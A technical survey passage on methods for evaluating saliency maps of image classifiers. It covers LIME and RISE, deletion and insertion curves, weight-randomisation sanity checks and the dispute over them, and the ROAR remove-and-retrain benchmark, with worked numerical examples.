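The main rival among methods that need only inputs and outputs was LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced two years earlier. For images, it first divides the photograph into superpixels. The default algorithm for this is Quick-Shift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). LIME then greys out random selections of superpixels, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. If zᵢ is 1 when superpixel i is visible and 0 when it is grey, LIME looks for the weights w that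 minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the altered copy and the original photograph x, so copies that resemble the original count for more. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those K. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for photographs. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

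"Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, describes two ways the method can fail. If the network is far from linear even close to the image being explained, no set of weights will be faithful, although the error of the fit can reveal this. LIME also cannot explain behaviour that does not depend on which superpixels are visible, such as labelling every sepia-toned picture "retro".

Given enough copies, LIME and RISE rank patches identically if both use the same patches, keep each one with probability ½ independently of the others, count all copies equally and keep all the weights. LIME's weight for patch i is then the average score with the patch minus the average score without it, and RISE's value is the overall average score plus half of that weight. Differences in practice must come from the choice of superpixels or a soft grid, the distance weighting, the limit of K, and the number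 of samples.

Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels, which may not match the region the network used. This problem is still open for some kinds of images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of segmenting scanned documents for LIME.

### The two curves, step by step

*RISE* also introduced the deletion and insertion scores in the form that most later work uses. Both take a photograph, a class and a finished importance map from any method. The deletion score works like this:

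1. Record the class probability for the intact photograph.
2. Set the N most important remaining pixels to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A deleted pixel set to zero is black in ordinary pixel values, or middle grey if the software has already subtracted the average colour. A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early.

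The insertion score starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. Each step copies in the next N most important pixels from the original, until the whole photograph is restored. A larger area under the insertion curve is better.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, suggest that a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross means that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops classifying the image as an albatross. This reading is exact only if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

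The curves extend comprehensiveness and sufficiency to every possible size of the chosen part. Subtracting the average comprehensiveness of the top-ranked pixels from the original probability gives the deletion area, and subtracting their average sufficiency gives the insertion area.

Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the photograph because inserting them on a plain canvas can create evidence that was never in the original. If the first region happens to be oval, the network may classify it as a balloon. Blurring removes most of the detail without surrounding the new region with sharp edges. For deletion, they found blur too weak, because a good classifier can often identify what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain. They therefore replace deleted pixels with a constant value, since the aim is "to fool the classifier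 as quickly as possible".

This is a questionable aim for a test of faithfulness, since a black patch can also fool a network by what it adds.

### The first results, and two controls

On ImageNet, RISE had the best score in every column. The sliding window method occludes part of the image with a 64 × 64 pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion (low is good) | ResNet50 insertion (high is good) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
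|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE has a clear lead on insertion. On deletion with VGG16, it beats LIME by only 0.0034, while its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. The table also includes no trivial maps for comparison.

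Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, supply two. They scored twelve existing methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, along with a random map and a bright spot in the centre. These are some of their results:

| Map | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Bright centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |
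| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.675 |

On VGG16, deleting pixels in random order scores better than deleting them in the order given by RISE, LIME or occlusion. Only one of the twelve existing methods beat the random order. This is probably because scattered holes disrupt the network more than one cleared region does, as with the single-pixel maps in SWAG's deletion test.

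RISE clearly outscores the random map on insertion, but a map that is just bright at the centre scores 58% of the way from the random map to RISE on ResNet-50 and 61% on VGG16. Much of a good insertion score can therefore come from the subject being in the centre of the image.

RISE has two further advantages that have little to do with the network it explains. The first is that its maps are smooth. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid of another masking method on MobileNetV2, a small CNN. As the grid became finer and the maps sharper, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper concludes that insertion favours spread-out maps, which helps RISE because its 7 × 7 grid is coarse.

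The other is the filler. RISE and the deletion test both set removed pixels to zero. Covert and colleagues measured the effect of this match, using a 14-layer CNN and 100 MNIST digits. They made one set of maps with RISE's recipe, averaging over masks that set pixels to zero. For a second set, they kept the averaging but handled missing pixels with a surrogate, a separate model trained to cope with them. They tracked the loss, which rises as the prediction gets worse, so a *large* deletion area is good here. When the test set pixels to zero, RISE's recipe scored 9.51 and the surrogate version 2.91. When the test used the surrogate instead, the same maps scored 0.33 and 1.72.

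### Two patches with the same evidence

Even with a perfect filler, the two curves can disagree about which ranking is best. Take an image with four patches, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a classifier whose score is

6 · max(a, b) + 2c + d

Patches a and b are like the two strips of grass beside the cow. Either one adds 6 points to the score, and adding the other changes nothing. The full image scores 9, and deleting a, b, c and d in turn gives scores of 9, 3, 1 and 0. With steps of ¼, the trapezoid rule gives an area under the deletion curve of ¼ · (9/2 + 9 + 3 + 1 + 0/2) = 4.375.

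| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 9, 9, 3, 1, 0 | 4.375 | 0, 6, 6, 8, 9 | 6.125 |
| a, c, d, b | 9, 9, 7, 6, 0 | 6.625 | 0, 6, 8, 9, 9 | 6.875 |
| c, d, a, b | 9, 7, 6, 6, 0 | 5.875 | 0, 2, 3, 9, 9 | 4.625 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 9, 8.25, 6.5, 3.75, 0 | 5.75 | 0, 3.75, 6.5, 8.25, 9 | 5.75 |

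You have to remove both a and b to lower the score quickly, so the best order for deletion ranks b second. Inserting either one is enough to raise the score quickly, so the best order for insertion ranks b last. Each order is the only best one for its curve, except that a and b are interchangeable and can be swapped. The best order for insertion does worse on deletion than a random order.

The third order comes from masking one patch at a time. Masking c lowers the score by 2 and masking d lowers it by 1. Masking a or b alone doesn't change the score, because the other strip is still there. All four measurements are correct, but the ranking does worse than the average order on both curves.

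When each patch is visible half the time, RISE scores patches a and b at 7.5 each, c at 7 and d at 6.5. LIME without distance weighting scores them at 3, 3, 2 and 1. Both methods produce the order a, b, c, d, which is the best for deletion but not for insertion.

When evidence is redundant, a single ranking can't be the best answer to both questions. b belongs near the top of a ranking that shows what would destroy the label, but at the bottom of one that shows the smallest part that supports it. A ranked list can't express the network's actual rule, "a or b". A mediocre score on one curve is therefore weak evidence against a method unless the method is claimed to answer that curve's question. Subtracting one area from the other doesn't remove the conflict. In this example, it favours a, b, c, d by 1.75 to 0.25, but only because the deletion areas differ more than the insertion areas.

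For the general problem, Hama and colleagues study the order given by Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Ranking by Shapley value is optimal when the output is an increasing function of a plain sum, as in logistic regression, but may not be when the inputs interact in other ways. In the example, the Shapley values are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so ranking by them does not give the best insertion area.

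Hama and colleagues also describe how the choice of filler can make deletion and insertion tests disagree. Suppose changing a few carefully chosen pixels alters the label. The classification will appear to depend on few pixels in a deletion test that uses the altered image as its filler, but it may appear to depend on many in an insertion test that starts from a blurred image. They consider both results correct because the tests measure different things.

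If both tests use the same filler, inserting the k most important pixels gives the same image as deleting all the others, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. An insertion curve is therefore a deletion curve for the reversed list. In the example, inserting d, c, b, a gives an area of 4.375, the same as deleting a, b, c, d. Petsiuk and colleagues use black for one test and blur for the other, so their two scores differ in filler as well as in which end of the list they start from.

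### Order without size

Both algorithms use the map only to sort the pixels. Any change that preserves the order, such as doubling every value or squaring positive ones, leaves the curves unchanged. A map with the values 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 gets the same score as one with 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 if the order is the same, although the first suggests that one patch mattered far more than the others and the second that all four mattered about equally. The curves can't test the stronger claim that a pixel's value predicts how much the classifier's score will change.

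Danese and colleagues tested RISE on photographs of industrial products with marked defects. A pixel inside the defect outranked a nearby pixel outside it 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But only 2.1% of the map's total heat fell inside the box around the defect, barely more than the 1.9% for a random map. Such a small share is expected if every pixel's value includes the average score over all masks. Neither number measures faithfulness, because the defects are human labels, but together they show that a map can rank pixels well even when its colours are nearly meaningless as quantities.

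Using only the order also gives weight to differences that may be noise. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) objects that many pixels in a typical map have values close to zero, so tiny differences determine their order, and once the test reaches them, the rest of the curve is close to that of a random map. Samek and colleagues avoided most of this by stopping after 15.7% of the image. The deletion test in *RISE* continues to the last pixel, so a method has to rank even the patches it scores as equally irrelevant. Danese and colleagues' method gives many patches the same value, often zero, so they add a second, weaker map to break the ties.

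The sign of the values raises a similar problem. The map doesn't determine whether strong evidence against the class should rank high, so the tester has to decide before the test starts. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), the method under test leads by a wide margin when only evidence for the class determines the order, but the lead shrinks when strong evidence against the class also ranks high.

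### How researchers use the curves now

Eight years after *RISE*, papers on new methods still report both areas, often measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses them to compare a new variant of CAM with older ones on ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, and includes RISE among the competing methods in its tests on vision transformers. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce rankings that score well on both curves.

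Some papers now make narrower claims about what the scores show. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* describes them as a test of faithfulness under one way of altering the image, and reports separate measures for the size and sign of the attribution values. Danese and colleagues also report how well each map locates marked objects, because they consider neither kind of score sufficient by itself.

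The procedure has changed for very large images. A tumour or defect may cover less than 0.01% of the picture, so a first step of 1% could remove all the evidence. Danese and colleagues start with much smaller steps and then enlarge them. For microscope slides of more than a billion pixels, they remove only the top 0.1 to 10% of the tissue patches, similar to the early stop of 2015. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the test to a non-CNN model that answers in text. They measure the curves at only three points, after changing 5, 15 and 30% of the pixels.

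The 2018 ranking of methods has not held on every dataset. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with RISE on 200 photographs of defective products. On a version of ResNet18, Grad-CAM had a much better deletion area (0.413 against 0.886 for RISE), but RISE had a better insertion area (0.905 against 0.846 for Grad-CAM). On DenseNet121, Grad-CAM was better on both, with a deletion area of 0.671 against 0.938 and an insertion area of 0.944 against 0.937.

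## Randomising the network: the 2018 sanity checks and the dispute over them

Deletion and insertion tests alter the image and leave the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the image, randomised the network's weights to destroy what it had learned, and checked whether the saliency map changed. If a map looks the same before and after, it can't depend on what the network learned, even if it outlines the object neatly.

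There was already reason to doubt some saliency maps. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network or training data, yet its output on ImageNet photographs looked strikingly like those maps.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The parameter randomisation test replaces learned weights with random numbers. Cascading randomisation starts at the layer that produces the class scores and works down towards the image. Each step randomises one more layer, or block of layers, and produces a new map, until the whole network is random. Independent randomisation randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, which shows which layers a map depends on.

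The label randomisation test trains a new network of the same design on shuffled labels, where a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7. No rule connects the images to these labels, so the network has to memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, but the networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared the networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

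"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 steps. It also ran the test on two smaller networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with none, each trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The label test covered only the smaller networks, so it doesn't show how the methods behave on photographs.

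Four measures compared each new map with the original:

- Spearman rank correlation of the signed values, which checks whether the pixels keep their order from most negative to most positive.
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.
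- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the edges in each part of a map.

On all four measures, 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. To calibrate them, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero.

The two rank correlations can differ widely. Suppose four patches have the values 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and −4, −3, 2 and 1 after it. The absolute values haven't changed, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is −0.2.

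### What changed and what stayed

| Method | Random weights, from the top down | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline stays, signed ranking collapses | Outline stays, signs change |

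Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed either. In the last row, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the absolute rank correlation stayed high. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, which someone looking at the map would have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but this result depends on the choice of measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least, close to guided backpropagation's.

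Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a software error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were randomised. The claim that no change to the network alters these maps was therefore too strong, but it still holds for the upper layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16 with their own code, the guided backpropagation map stayed the same.

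### Where the outlines come from

Integrated gradients (with a black baseline) and gradient × input both multiply by the pixel values, so the black background of a digit stays blank whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the shape in the image still dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the weights (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021).

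Even plain gradients can trace edges in an untrained CNN. Take a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter w, then ReLU, and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l), for k and l from −1 to 1

where a is 1 where the ReLU lets a number through and 0 where it doesn't. In an evenly coloured area, all nine values of a are the same, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient changes. The outline therefore appears in the map although the filter has learned nothing.

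### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed the effect in a CNN with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

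A small example shows why. A patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the network has eight filters: (0.38, 0.92), (0.92, 0.38), (0.92, −0.38), (0.38, −0.92) and the negatives of these four. The dot product with the patch is positive for the four listed filters and negative for the other four, whose outputs ReLU sets to zero. The class "cat" gives the four active filters the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, and "dog" gives them the opposite weights.

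| | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: add the active filters with their weights | (0, 1.08) | (0, −1.08) |
| Guided backpropagation: add only those with positive weights | (1.30, 0.54) | (1.30, −0.54) |

The gradients for the two classes are exact opposites, and neither resembles the patch. Both guided backpropagation maps partly resemble the patch. A filter is active only if it somewhat resembles the patch, so adding active filters without subtracting any recovers the patch. With many random filters, the second number averages out and the two classes get the same map.

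Small filters make this recovery easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that recovering a colour image with an error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand 3 × 3 filters. A network without convolutions gave a poorer picture with 70,000 hidden units than a CNN did with 64 filters.

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, because their weights are no longer random. Nie and colleagues argue that recovery in these networks is partial. Trained first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges are missing from the recovered image, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The result looks like a clean drawing of the object, which is what a viewer hopes to see.

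Their experiments on VGG-16 support this account. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network label it "busby", a fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map barely changed. They also kept the trained weights up to the last block of convolutional layers and randomised the rest, which gave almost the same map as the fully trained network. Randomising only the first layer blurred the map. So guided backpropagation does depend on the network's weights, but mainly on those of the lower layers and very little on those that separate one class from another.

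### The same fault in other backpropagation rules

Sixt and colleagues examined eight methods that change the rules of backpropagation and found that the results of seven did not depend on the later layers. The seven included common variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Some of these pass relevance down only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every vector to the same direction.

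The effect is visible within a few layers. Suppose every layer uses the matrix

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 |

and the relevance starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After one layer it is (0.70, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.60). After two, it is (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). After four layers, both are (0.57, 0.43) to two decimal places, and the map no longer depends on the class.

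In real networks, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the methods with this fault, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. DeepLIFT was the only one of the eight methods without the fault, because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. The basic LRP rule doesn't have the fault either. In networks made only of linear layers, ReLU and max pooling, it is equivalent to gradient × input. A result for "LRP" therefore means little unless the paper specifies the rule.

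Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute part of the rank-1 explanation. If it were complete, no change to the upper layers would affect the maps. But when they set most of the upper weights of VGG-16 to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They attribute the behaviour of both guided backpropagation and LRP to the removal of negative terms, which makes the map resemble the image as long as enough varied filters stay active.

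Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which image information the network used, not how important it was. This more modest claim fits the evidence better, but the maps still don't explain a class score, because a map that is nearly the same for "cat" and "dog" can't explain why the network chose "cat".

### What a failure proves and a pass does not

If randomising the weights in a network's top layers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map doesn't depend on those weights. They turn features into class scores, so the map can't faithfully explain the score. This test has an advantage over most others because it doesn't require anyone to judge where the object is or choose a replacement for missing pixels.

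Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a method can pass even if its maps contain no information about how the network handles the image. For example, a method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and paint the resulting numbers over the photograph. The same network would always produce the same map, but changing a single weight would produce a completely different one. The method's similarity scores would therefore be close to zero, the best possible result.

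Researchers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP so that they pass, by adding a step that compares the gradients of all the class scores and sets some pixels to zero. This step may well make the maps more specific to a class, but passing doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the ones that mattered. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

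### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, doubt that failing the randomisation test always means a method is insensitive to the network's weights. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A CNN with random weights already forms usable features, so its map may highlight the digit, as would a faithful map of the trained network. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the weights.

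They therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map:

- In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete.
- In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- For the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and a ResNet18 learned the task to about 77% accuracy.

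In all three, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, just as plain gradients did. On the pairs of pictures, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both halves.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the network, and it shows that MNIST was a poor choice of task. But the evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and covers only two methods. It also doesn't address the more damaging finding, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes within one network. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn to filter them out in its lower layers, and guided backpropagation will then leave them out too. If a network can recognise both espressos and baboons, the method may still produce the same map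 for either class.

### Noise scores best

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two tests. In the first, they blurred the top-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the class probability fell on three CNNs. It fell much further when the patches were ranked by guided backpropagation or several variants of LRP than when they were ranked by gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients. But in the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

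They blame the similarity measure for part of this. For a window in two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the two maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average and SSIM is close to zero. Gradient maps are noisy to begin with, so they score well partly because they are noisy. A smooth map such as Grad-CAM's has no such help.

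They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same in the cascading test. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in every map. Skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so one would expect similar maps.

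Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, and a unit above them combines both with random weights. Their formula gives a probability of at most about 3% that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution. The same regions of the photograph would therefore dominate the output before and after randomisation.

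Zheng and colleagues tested this last idea by tracing back only the weakest 10% of the active units in VGG-16. Maps traced from the upper layers were almost the same as those from the strongest 10%, so large activations are probably not the main reason these maps survive randomisation.

The objection about noise is the strongest of the four, and it rules out using the similarity score to rank methods. The other three explain why a faithful map might stay somewhat similar after randomisation, but not why it should look the same for a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation's success on blurred patches doesn't show that its maps are faithful either, because a method that redraws the object's edges will direct the test to pixels that activate many units, and blurring those will lower almost any class score. Most of the critics had also helped to introduce LRP, though their argument about noise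 doesn't depend on LRP being right.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They want researchers to use the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. They also report an earlier reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who pointed out that integrated gradients pass if the map keeps its signs. This is fair for someone who uses the signed values, but many published heat maps show only absolute values and would still mislead viewers.

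### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these faults. They first randomised the layers from the bottom up instead of the top down, which destroys the features before they reach the upper layers. In either order, randomising a single layer reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet to chance. But from the bottom up, every method's maps changed more, including those of guided backpropagation and LRP. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that the lower layers shape these maps.

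To reduce noise, their smooth version of the test averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before the comparison. Gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If SSIM's bias towards noisy maps had caused most of the difference between methods, the gap should have shrunk much more.

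The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and calculates their entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

On this score, guided backpropagation ranks above plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result. There is reason to distrust this reversal, because guided backpropagation draws only the object's edges in a trained network, leaving the rest nearly blank, but redraws the whole photograph in fine detail in a random one. That change alone would probably raise the entropy and produce a good score, even though redrawing the photograph is the behaviour that disqualified the method.

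The score also ignores position. If a Grad-CAM map's bright spot moved from the cow to the grass without changing its values, the entropy would stay the same, so the test would detect no change. Maps of random numbers, which ought to come last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (an average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the image) and one form of LRP.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was, by checking whether its results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and methods, at least one revised test beat the original. On the digits, the score sometimes improved a lot, for example from 0.600 to 0.740, where 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, none of the gains exceeded one standard deviation. Averaging over noisy copies is the safer of the two repairs because it still checks whether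 the map itself has changed.

### How researchers use the test now

Papers that propose new methods mostly use the test in its original form and treat it as a minimum requirement. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) randomised successive layers of a classifier, found that the saliency maps became less and less similar to the originals, and counted this as a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did the same for HiT, which is a vision transformer rather than a CNN and is designed to explain its output patch by patch.

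The HiT experiment still randomised from the top down and compared absolute values, despite the objections to both. Both choices tend to keep maps similar, so neither makes the test easier for HiT. Its maps changed greatly once all the blocks were random. When only the final classification layer was random, the rank correlation between the two maps fell more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The size of the drop again depended on the measure, so it can't reliably be used to compare HiT with other methods.

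## Removing pixels and retraining: what a deleted patch should be replaced with

Randomising a network's weights shows whether a map depends on them, but not whether the highlighted patches mattered. To find that out, a tester has to remove the patches. If the CNN was trained on intact photographs, replacing patches with black squares breaks the usual machine learning assumption that test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The score may then fall because the picture is damaged rather than because evidence is lost.

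Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, demonstrate this with a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 mislabelled it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" whether they masked the most important parts, the least important parts or random ones. A picture dotted with black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, so the network was probably classifying the mask.

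The same thing happened across ImageNet. With half of each image blacked out in patches of 16 × 16 pixels, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Labels often changed even when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

Jain and colleagues then ran a deletion test on ResNet-50 with four rankings: LIME's ranking for that network, LIME's rankings for a second ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, and a random order. Deleting patches in any of the four orders changed the predicted label at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that tests which delete pixels, blur them or fill them with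 the average colour often fail to separate valid maps from random ones.

The filler affects the maps too. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight filler colours, the top patches agreed across colours hardly more than random selections would. Brunke et al. (2020), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, also found that supposedly neutral replacement images influence both the maps and their evaluation.

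### ROAR: remove the pixels, then train again

If the trouble is that the network has never met such images, one remedy is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
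3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels removed.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels and trained five networks for each setting, because results vary between training runs.

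Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show how a deletion test without retraining can mislead. Only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

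The results for common saliency maps were poor. These are accuracies on ImageNet after retraining, where lower is better:

| What ranks the pixels | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Plain gradients | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
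| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than a random order. This is nearly right, but guided backpropagation did slightly better than the random order on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. That exception matters because most people look at the top 10% of a heat map.

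The methods in the last two rows of the table add random noise to the photograph 15 times and compute a map for each noisy copy. Classic SmoothGrad takes the mean of those maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 on four noisy copies, and another has 1 on all four. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared 9 and 1, and VarGrad 9 and 0. So SmoothGrad ranks the second pixel above the first, while the other two methods do the opposite.

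Classic SmoothGrad ranked pixels poorly. On Food-101, a network trained on intact images reached 84.54% accuracy, and one retrained after removing the top 90% of pixels in classic SmoothGrad's order still reached 83.14%. This is probably partly because sorting by signed values puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom, so they are removed last, though they may be as informative as strongly positive ones. Squaring the values of single maps, without averaging, made their rankings slightly better than a random order. Squaring alone does not account for the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues do not explain.

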